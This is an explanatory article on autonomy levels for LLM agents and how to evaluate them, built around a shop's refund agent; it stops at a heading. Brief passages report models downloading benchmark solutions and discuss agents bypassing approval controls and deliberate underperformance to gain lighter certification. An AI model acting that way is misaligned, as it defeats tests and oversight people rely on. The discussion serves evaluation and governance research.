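# Levels of autonomy in LLM agents and the evaluation metrics each level needs

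## The parts of an LLM agent and of an evaluation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for instance by searching a database, editing a file or issuing a payment. Some systems write one answer and stop, some take a few actions while a person watches, and some work alone for hours or days. A system's level of autonomy is how far its design lets it operate without its user. As that level rises, a tester has more to check, because the system can act on a mistake, for example by paying a wrong refund, before a person has the chance to catch it.

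### From text to action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a model produces text inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, which contains all the instructions and material the model receives. It then translates the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. The model generates new tokens from these one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. Each new token is normally drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) for a single call. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything from an earlier step that should influence a later one has to be in the prompt again.

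A model on its own can write "I have refunded your order", but it can't issue the refund. To do that, it needs a scaffold, which is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop. Many developers now call this a harness. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, each with its name, description and arguments.

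Suppose an online shop runs its returns desk on such a system, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken.

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces a tool call in place of a reply: the name of the order-search function, with the customer's order number as its argument.
3. The scaffold checks that it permits this call, then runs the function. Up to this point nothing outside the model has happened.
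4. The scaffold appends the call and its result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model produces a second call, this time to the refund function. The scaffold runs it and appends the confirmation.
6. The model produces an ordinary message to the customer with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The trajectory of such a run is the full record of its model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Each call lengthens the prompt, so the scaffold has to keep the total within the context window. Codex does this by replacing the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. A run can end with a final message, but OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the common exit conditions.

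*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop and writes an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. At step t, the environment (the files, databases or websites in which the agent acts) is in some state e_t. The scaffold reads from the environment and selects a context c_t from the goal, the earlier observations and its own stored notes. The model then draws a proposal y_t from the distribution M(· | c_t). If the scaffold approves the proposal, it executes a corresponding action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state e_{t+1}. The notation is useful because it distinguishes y_t from a_t. One proposal may lead to several actions or to none. When the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, the model may have proposed the wrong call, or the scaffold may have removed the correct order number from c_t.

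Scaffolds vary widely in how much they add to the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three that programmers use. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and never trims the history. Claude Code and OpenCode provide separate tools for searching and editing files, include lengthy standing instructions, and shorten the history automatically.

### Workflows and agents

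In the kettle example, the model rather than the code determined that a refund would follow the order search. A developer can also write such a sequence in advance, and *Building effective agents*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, uses this difference to distinguish workflows from agents. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" connect the models and tools, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Routing is a typical workflow, in which a model sorts incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and the program sends each type down its own path. The model chooses only the category, and the developer has decided everything else. Anthropic's newer *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the same criterion, describing an agent as deciding for itself how to achieve what the user wants "rather than following a fixed script".

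A tester can list the paths through a workflow and try each one. This may not be possible for an agent, since Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

OpenAI makes roughly the same distinction in different words. Its practical guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, because in those the model does not control what happens next. The guide uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, so its agents perform workflows, whereas Anthropic treats agents as an alternative to workflows. OpenAI's wording also varies between documents. *A business leader's guide to working with agents* requires that the system can "plan, decide, and act independently", and the current developer documentation mentions working with other agents and keeping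 context across steps. A program that looks up one order and refunds it would arguably meet the practical guide's definition but not the one in the business leader's guide, because it does no planning.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the wider literature and find no standard definition either. They worry that researchers may give the same name to a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps and one that adapts over time, although each needs different tests. This section's opening definition, a model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, covers everything from a single tool call upwards. It does not specify how much the system does alone, which is a matter of degree and needs a separate scale.

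### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation gives a system an input and applies a rule to its output. Most of the vocabulary below follows Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. In the broken kettle example, the inputs would be the customer's message and an order database in a known state, and the agent would succeed if exactly one refund, for the right amount, existed at the end. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers usually run several because a model's output varies. The environment is the part of the world in which the agent acts during a trial. Testers normally use a copy so that the test doesn't send refunds to real customers.

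A grader scores some aspect of a trial. It can be a program that inspects the database, a person, or a second language model (an LLM judge). It can score the trajectory or the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. The trajectory and the outcome may not match. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

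A metric is a rule for turning such verdicts into a number. The most common metric is the success rate, the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials. Liu and Han ran the model Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code three times on the same 45 difficult programming tasks. It passed 36, 37 and 36 of them, or 109 of 135 trials, a success rate of 80.7%.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with environments and graders, that different teams can run to compare results. The 45 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. A repair counts as successful if the software then passes its tests. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. Its leaderboard generally averages the percentage of tasks solved over several runs of the full set, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

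A fault in any of these parts can distort the score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the increase can't be attributed to the grader alone. An environment can also give the agent access to the solution. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their trials. The two researchers discarded these early runs and cut off internet access. Some Terminal-Bench tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

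### Whose score it is

Leaderboards tend to print a percentage next to a model's name. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that this score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Their clearest example is SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of programming tasks. Six leading models spanned 4.9 percentage points in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it ran in Claude Code instead. They also cite a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two scaffolds on a smaller benchmark. They conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar strength.

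Liu and Han give reasons to doubt that this holds in general. Most published comparisons rest on a single run per combination, but scores can vary between identical runs. Liu and Han cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who reran unchanged set-ups ten times and saw scores spread by up to 6 points. Some comparisons are also uneven. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 difficult tasks, switching scaffolds changed the results of a median 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run unchanged. Four of the models also attempted a set of 445 tasks, on which eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

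A few differences were too large to dismiss. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, where many responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The comparison includes reruns, so it is better evidence than the single-run gaps. It suggests that swapping one mature coding scaffold for another usually has little effect on the success rate, though nobody can tell beforehand which pairings will be exceptions. The swap can still change the cost a lot. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found success rates 0 to 8 points apart but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

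The evidence is thinner outside programming. *τ*-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, includes retail tasks similar to those of a returns desk. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's average score on *τ*-bench by 0.267. This difference amounts to four of the fifteen tasks, each run once, and the noise from a single trial was about half as large. How much scaffolds agree on model rankings also depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the agreement at 0.852 for the hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.151 for a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain.

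The environment also affects an agent's score, including how much memory the computer has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, scaffold and tasks but different limits on computing resources. The agent scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest, partly because strict limits killed some trials during brief peaks in memory use. With more than about three times the recommended resources, the agent also began to solve tasks by methods that need the extra memory, such as installing large software packages, so the test itself became easier. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's procedure to set the time, processor and memory limits for each task in version 4.0.

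A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and environment. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. Someone who wants to evaluate the model itself should test it in several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how far the conclusions change. A shop that is about to let an agent issue refunds needs to evaluate the whole agent, so it should test the model with the scaffold, tools and permissions it will have when serving customers.

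### The returns agent in five versions

The shop could build its returns system in at least five ways.

- **Answering a question.** A customer asks whether the shop takes back opened headphones. The system has the text of the returns policy in its prompt and writes a reply. It has no tools and changes nothing, so it is not yet an agent.
- **Looking up an order and issuing a refund.** This is the kettle case. The model has an order search and a refund function, and it must pick the right one and fill in the right order and amount.
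- **Arranging a return of several items under constraints.** A customer wants to send back three items from two orders, exchange one of them for another size, and have a courier collect everything before Friday. One item was part of a discounted set, so its return changes the price of the rest. The model has to work out the steps and their order, and revise them if no courier is free.
- **Passing on a suspected fraud.** A customer reports an empty parcel for the third time in two months. The agent should not settle this claim itself. It transfers the case, with the order history and the conversation so far, to a specialist, who may be a person or another agent.
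- **Running the returns desk for a month.** The agent works through incoming requests day and night, follows up late parcels and keeps its own records, while the shop's staff look in only occasionally.

The shop could use the same model in all five, changing only the tools, the instructions, the permissions and how long the loop runs before a person looks at the result.

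## What a level of autonomy measures

Of the shop's five returns systems, the one that runs the desk for a month is clearly the most autonomous. The order of the other four depends on what autonomy means. The system that answers policy questions may send its replies with nobody checking them, while the refund system may need a clerk's approval for every payment. The question-answering system is then more autonomous than the refund system if autonomy means working unsupervised, but less autonomous if it means being able to change something.

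Published scales differ in the same way, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's six-level scale to a group of experimental agents. Level 3 on that scale requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a person. In *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of chemistry systems, level 3 means completing a physical laboratory workflow and responding to its results. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) ranks medical agents by how far they act without a clinician's confirmation, and no current system fully reaches level 3, the top level on that scale.

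Most of these differences arise because some scales measure the model's control over the program, others the user's part in the work, and others the system's abilities and the limits an organisation puts on them.

### Control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks systems by how far the model's output determines which code runs. It adapts its levels from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues.

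| Level | What the model's output does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's course | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Selects one of the program's paths | How each function works | When it runs |
| Tool call | Supplies a tool's name and its arguments | What the program does | How it does it |
| Multi-step agent | Determines the next step and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
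| Fully autonomous agent | Becomes new code, which the system runs | Nothing | Everything |

Adjacent levels differ only slightly in code. A router is an if-statement whose condition is the model's answer, and a multi-step agent is a loop that repeats until the model ends it. A programmer can often tell the level by reading the source code.

These definitions don't mention supervision. Mitchell and colleagues expect the user's input to fall as the level rises, but the table doesn't require it. A returns agent that stops for a clerk's approval before each refund and one that runs overnight without supervision are both multi-step agents, although the shop would want to test them differently.

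### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures autonomy by how little a system's design involves the user, meaning the person or other agent that made the request. The paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends largely on the available tools. In its example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

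The scale has five levels. To show that the levels don't depend on the model, Feng and colleagues describe the same model, with the same tools, handling the same request at each level. The request is to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the research and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms. It takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves the action.
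- Level 2, the user as collaborator. Both of them plan and work, often in parallel. The user can edit anything the agent has produced and take over at any moment.
- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for preferences or expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
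- Level 5, the user as observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues assigned levels to several products as they stood in June 2025. They placed ChatGPT Canvas, a shared writing space, at level 1, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator at level 2, and Gemini Deep Research at level 3. They propose finding the level of an unfamiliar agent through an assisted evaluation, in which a tester gradually adds human help until the agent succeeds.

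Feng and colleagues' scale conflicts with Mirsky's over requests for help. An agent that consults its user more often ranks lower on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is more involved. On Mirsky's scale, an agent must be able to recognise its own limits and hand over to move up from level 2 to level 3. *Agents of Chaos* places its agents at level 2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owners, even though they could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves.

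### Capability and permission

A company that deploys an agent also has to decide how much of the agent's ability to use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil approaches this decision. The paper compares the agent to an employee who can do a job but still needs a signature first, and it uses separate scales for capability and permission.

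| Level | Capability (C): the system can | Permission (A): the organisation lets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide results when called | Run a bounded task each time a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people do everything else ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision ("eyes on") |
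| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions within policies set beforehand ("mind off") |

The quoted phrases describe the person's role. At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit any damage.

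Reviewers rate the capability first, and this rating caps the permission, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. They then look for a permitted level at which the company finds the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents that detect gaps, read job logs and start repairs. Each specialised agent is at C3, but the combined system is at C4 because it can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out. The company permits only A3 because an unsupervised backfill job (one that reloads missing data) can corrupt downstream data. A person therefore approves the consequential repairs and can step in or reverse them. The company could also run the same system at A2, as an adviser, without changing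 its capability rating.

A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3, and the company holds it at A2. The repairs to the sensor data are easy to check against the real data, but there is no such check on advice about which equipment to put down a well, and nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is installed.

These cases show that reviewers can apply the two scales to real systems. It is unclear whether the method prevents accidents, because Zheng and colleagues report no error or incident rates and both examples come from the company that devised it.

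The refund agent shows how the four properties can change separately. If the shop replaces the model with a better one, the agent's capability rises. If the agent gets a new tool that cancels orders, its agency increases. If the developer removes the step where a clerk confirms each payment, the agent has more autonomy. Permission is the shop's decision about how much of this to use. For example, the software may offer a mode without confirmations, but the shop may forbid its staff to switch it on.

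### Where the levels came from

The idea of levels is much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. The best-known descendant is J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard for driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car has a single assistance system, and at level 2 it combines several while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specified conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. The scheme has spread well beyond cars; *Data Agents* (2026), for instance, uses the same six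 levels for systems that prepare and analyse data. Its highest level is a "fully autonomous" data scientist, which does not yet exist.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also adapt the SAE levels, from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). Their A-numbers are unrelated to those of Zheng and colleagues. They treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They rate both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. But AlphaGo has an efficacy of 1 out of 5 and the lowest generality a working system can have, because it can only play the board game Go in a simulated environment. Claude scores 3 on both. Knowing that both systems are at A.3 is therefore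 little help in deciding what to test. Lassiter and Bent likewise make autonomy one of five dimensions, with interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

### The objection to a single ladder

The US military tried for years to use such levels in designing unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of the resulting studies in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and advised the Department of Defense to abandon the levels. The board called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator worked together. The levels also implied that a vehicle operates at one level for an entire mission, but a drone might hold its course automatically while a person interprets its camera images, which puts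 it at several levels at once.

The board wanted designers to assign each function explicitly to the person or the computer, to allow that assignment to change between phases of a mission, and to state the drawbacks of each choice for the rest of the system. The returns agent shows why this is reasonable. In one conversation it may look up an order unaided, wait for a clerk to approve a large refund, and leave a suspected fraud entirely to a specialist, so a single number for the conversation would not show who handled each task.

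A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that autonomy has two meanings that cannot be combined in a single scale. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a good deal by themselves, but a large team of engineers directed them closely because failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake, giving a system more freedom than its ability warrants, over-trust. Zheng and colleagues' scales for capability and permission closely resemble self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

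If a machine can be low on one dimension and high on the other, it isn't always clear which of two machines is more autonomous. How autonomous a machine looks also depends on its task. A thermostat looks highly autonomous only because its job is narrow enough to do without help or supervision, and it would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

One defense of levels is that critics blame them for a use nobody planned. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* remarks that Sheridan and Verplank never intended to guide system design. The Defense Science Board partly agrees. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, it writes that people often misread Sheridan's taxonomy as a series of steps of increasing difficulty. SAE, too, offers its levels mainly as a common vocabulary. But people easily treat a numbered scale with "full" at the top as a plan, and an article from Technology and Society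 complains that the driving levels point in one direction without addressing whether the destination is desirable.

Another answer is to give each function its own level. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) does this for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The returns agent could then be fully automatic in looking up orders and largely manual in paying refunds. A designer would still have to specify how these levels change over time.

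The remaining defence of levels is practical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators would apply the same rules to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and supervising others too little. Zheng and colleagues point out that their reviews include lawyers and risk managers, and that such a group applies a few clear levels more consistently than a complicated scheme.

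In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning remain unconvinced that levels predict how well people perform alongside automation in complex workplaces, and they ask why design advice still relies on them. A level seems to be a poor design plan and a weak predictor of performance, but it can still be a useful label if it specifies the property it measures and the function or mode it applies to.

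### Three systems that are hard to place

Some ordinary systems rank very differently on different scales. The table applies the published definitions to the calculator agent, a coding agent that writes and runs programs but needs approval for every command, and a product that offers both a chat window and half-hour research runs.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
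|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator agent, unattended | Tool call | Level 5 | C1, so at most A1 |
| Coding agent, every command approved | Fully autonomous agent | Level 1 by its controls, level 3 by its planning | C4, held at A3 |
| Chat window | Simple processor | Level 1 | C2 at A2 |
| Research run | Multi-step agent | Level 3 | C4 at A2 |

The calculator agent is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, in the middle of Mitchell and colleagues' and at the bottom of Zheng and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues measure how long it runs without its user, and it runs all day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably place it at A.1, for systems that automate a single task. If reviewers rated it C1, Zheng and colleagues' rules would not allow it to run unattended, because C1 systems may work only when a person calls them. This seems too strict for a program that does sums. Zheng and colleagues write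 that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of maximum levels does not include this exception.

The order reverses for the coding agent. The top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table requires only that the model creates new code and the system executes it, so this agent qualifies, even though it can't run any of its code without permission. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". A compulsory approval step is presumably such a constraint, so the agent would not be fully autonomous under that definition. The agent doesn't fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' levels either. Approval before every action belongs to level 1, but at level 1 the user does the planning, and here the agent does it.

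User approvals may also provide less control than they appear to. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. A programmer who clicks "allow" two hundred times in an afternoon formally controls every command, but in practice the agent is running almost alone, even though its assigned autonomy level has not changed.

The product with a chat window and research runs has no single level, which illustrates the Defense Science Board's objection. Its maker could assign a level to each mode, but the scales would still disagree about the research run. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is fairly autonomous because the agent plans and searches by itself and only consults the user. On Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, it is only decision support because the result is a document and a person decides what to do with it. The first scale is more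 informative for someone worried about wasted hours or unfocused searches, and the second for someone worried about damage.

### The case against full autonomy

The choice of definition also affects a policy argument. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building agents at the top level of their scale. They collected claims about agents' benefits and harms from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for several values, including efficiency and relevance, and increases the risk for privacy, safety, security and flexibility.

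Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at new code for security reasons. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance, for example by cutting off communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code may act in ways that nobody foresaw, and may even override the controls meant to stop it. Actions that look safe separately can also cause harm in combination. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks, and recommend systems that keep some human control.

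Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), which by some accounts would have to be fully autonomous. They note that some researchers want such a system, which might help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and that others want to build fully autonomous agents to understand human intelligence or to compensate for human error. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to Mitchell and colleagues' position, since they consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and its aims are reliably in line with human ones.

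Feng and colleagues cite the paper and agree about much of the danger. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they reject the idea that a more capable agent has to be more autonomous, because developers decide how often an agent must consult its user and can keep a very capable agent at level 1. They can also imagine good reasons for level 5, such as a sealed test environment, or material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse. They don't think a lower level guarantees safety either, since a level 4 agent that can earn money by itself after one click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

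The two papers disagree mainly about whether the controls will work. If an approval step reliably stops the agent, developers can set its autonomy separately from its abilities. But if the agent can write code that bypasses the step, the ability itself is the danger, as Mitchell and colleagues maintain. Neither paper measures how often agents bypass such controls. Mitchell and colleagues identify plausible ways for harm to occur but don't compare accident rates between levels, and Feng and colleagues base their levels on imagined scenarios and a classification of existing products.

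### Five rungs, with permission kept separate

To decide what to measure, a tester needs to know what a system is able to do, because each added ability brings new ways to fail. Five names cover the range:

1. A response generator returns text and takes no action. The shop's version answers questions about the returns policy.
2. A router chooses which of several fixed paths the program follows, as when the shop sorts its incoming messages.
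3. A tool-calling agent chooses tools and fills in their arguments. This is the agent that looks up the kettle order and refunds it.
4. A planning agent breaks a goal into steps and decides when to continue or stop, as the return of three items from two orders requires.
5. An autonomous agent is a planning agent that runs for long periods with little or no human involvement, such as the one that looks after the returns desk for a month.

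The lower four rungs closely follow Mitchell and colleagues. The top rung differs from theirs because writing and running code is now routine for coding agents, even those that stop for approval at every command. To run for a month, an agent must keep its records straight and recover from its own mistakes, and short tests reveal little about either ability. Only the upper three rungs describe LLM agents. Transferring a suspected fraud case has no rung of its own because any of the three kinds of agent can do it.

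The levels rank agents by what they can do, and what an agent is permitted to do without approval varies separately at each level. Suppose the tool-calling agent handles 200 refunds a day, of which 30 are for more than £50. If the shop requires approval for every refund, a clerk checks all 200. If it requires approval only above £50, the clerk checks 30 and the agent pays the other 170 by itself, up to 170 × £50 = £8,500 a day. With no approval rule, the clerk checks none, and only the size of the orders limits the total. The agent's model, tools, ability and rate of wrong proposals are the same in all three cases, but the amount of money that can leave the shop before anyone notices a mistake is very different.

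## How an agent's level of autonomy is established

A tester can establish how autonomous an agent is by reading its code, trying it with different amounts of human help, studying records of its use, or judging it from public documents. These methods can give different answers because the human involvement a developer designed, the help the agent needs and the supervision people actually give are separate things. For example, a shop's rule that a clerk approves refunds above £50 may be in the agent's code, in its instructions or only in the shop's habits, so reading the code could miss it.

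### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent from its scaffold code without running it, a method they first presented at a workshop in 2024. Inspecting code costs little, and the agent can't do damage during the evaluation. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the system's potential impact, and the other three concern oversight. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which many of the relevant settings have fixed names.

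| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools | Runs any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Access to that computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
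| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers rated ten AutoGen applications on five aspects of autonomy. Eight received the highest autonomy rating for actions and seven for human involvement, but all ten kept at least some logs. GPT-Academic received the highest rating for actions, environment and orchestration, but the lowest for human involvement because it always consults its user. Cihon and colleagues keep the five ratings separate instead of combining them into a single level, which seems right because it isn't obvious how much consultation would offset the freedom to run any code.

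The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can write their own tools, which the standard settings don't describe. The shop's refund function would be one such tool, so a rater who looked only at the settings would learn that the agent has tools, but not that one of them pays out money.

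Human involvement is hard to interpret even where raters agree. An AutoGen agent that "always" consults its user may still continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one subagent consults a person and others do not. The scoring rules place such a mixture in the middle, but the raters put Dream Team at the top and GraphRAG at the bottom. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer might depend on which actions need approval.

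Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. For example, an inspector might see from the code that a refund needs a clerk's approval, but not whether the clerk reads the request.

### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues propose an alternative called assisted evaluation, in which a person or a second AI agent is available to help. The tester sets a passing success rate, and the agent works alone in the first round. If it passes, it is at level 5 on their user-role scale. If it fails, the helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at level 4. Later rounds add more help, starting with advice and preferences, as at level 3, until the agent passes. The helper logs each contribution, and the tester uses the logs to assign the level. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so a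 tester may save money by starting at the level that seems most likely.

Suppose the shop tests its agent for multi-item returns on 200 past requests, with the pass threshold T set at 80%. The agent handles 124 correctly alone (62%), 142 with a clerk's approvals and rejections (71%), and 168 when it can also ask the clerk questions, such as how to split a discount (84%). It reaches the threshold only when it can consult the clerk, so it is at level 3.

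That level depends heavily on T, and Feng and colleagues propose no value for it. The same agent would be at level 5 with T at 60% and at level 4 with T at 70%. With T at 90%, it would need still more help and be at level 2 at most. Chance also affects the result, because with 200 requests the margin of error around 84% is about 5 points, so the agent's true success rate could be slightly below 80%.

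The test also may not measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. Their levels describe the involvement an agent is designed for, while the test measures the least involvement it needs to pass. If the shop installed a better model that handled 85% of requests alone, the agent would move from level 3 to level 5, even if its instructions and approval steps stayed the same. Conversely, a poor agent that runs all night without asking for anything would get a low level because it fails without help.

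Compulsory approvals cause a different problem. An agent that needs a clerk's approval before every action scores 0% in the first round. If it scores 84% once the clerk starts approving, it appears to be at level 4, although needing approval for every action puts it at level 1. A careful tester could notice this in the logs, but then the tester would be determining the level from the logs, and the success rates would add little.

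Other measures are clearer about which of the two they capture. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) openly measures ability, defining an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it completes above a chosen success rate. Its levels therefore depend on a threshold as well. *Molecular LLM Agents* suggests a measure of designed involvement, the number of mandatory human checks divided by the number of consequential decisions:

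R_H = N_gate / N_decision

For the shop, R_H is 30/200 = 0.15 if only refunds above £50 need approval, and 1 if all refunds do. Using a better model would not change either figure.

Neither measure separates useful questions from needless ones. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tries to do this with an LLM judge that reads the trajectory and lowers the autonomy score only for unnecessary steering, such as a user having to correct the agent's course. An agent that asked a customer for a missing order number would lose no points.

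Feng and colleagues hope that such evaluations could support autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to provide evidence that the agent stays within that level, and renew the certificate after changes such as a new tool. Under this scheme, a developer who wanted an agent to look less autonomous would benefit from a harder test, or from the agent doing badly on it, because a higher T puts the same agent at a lower level.

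### Records of use

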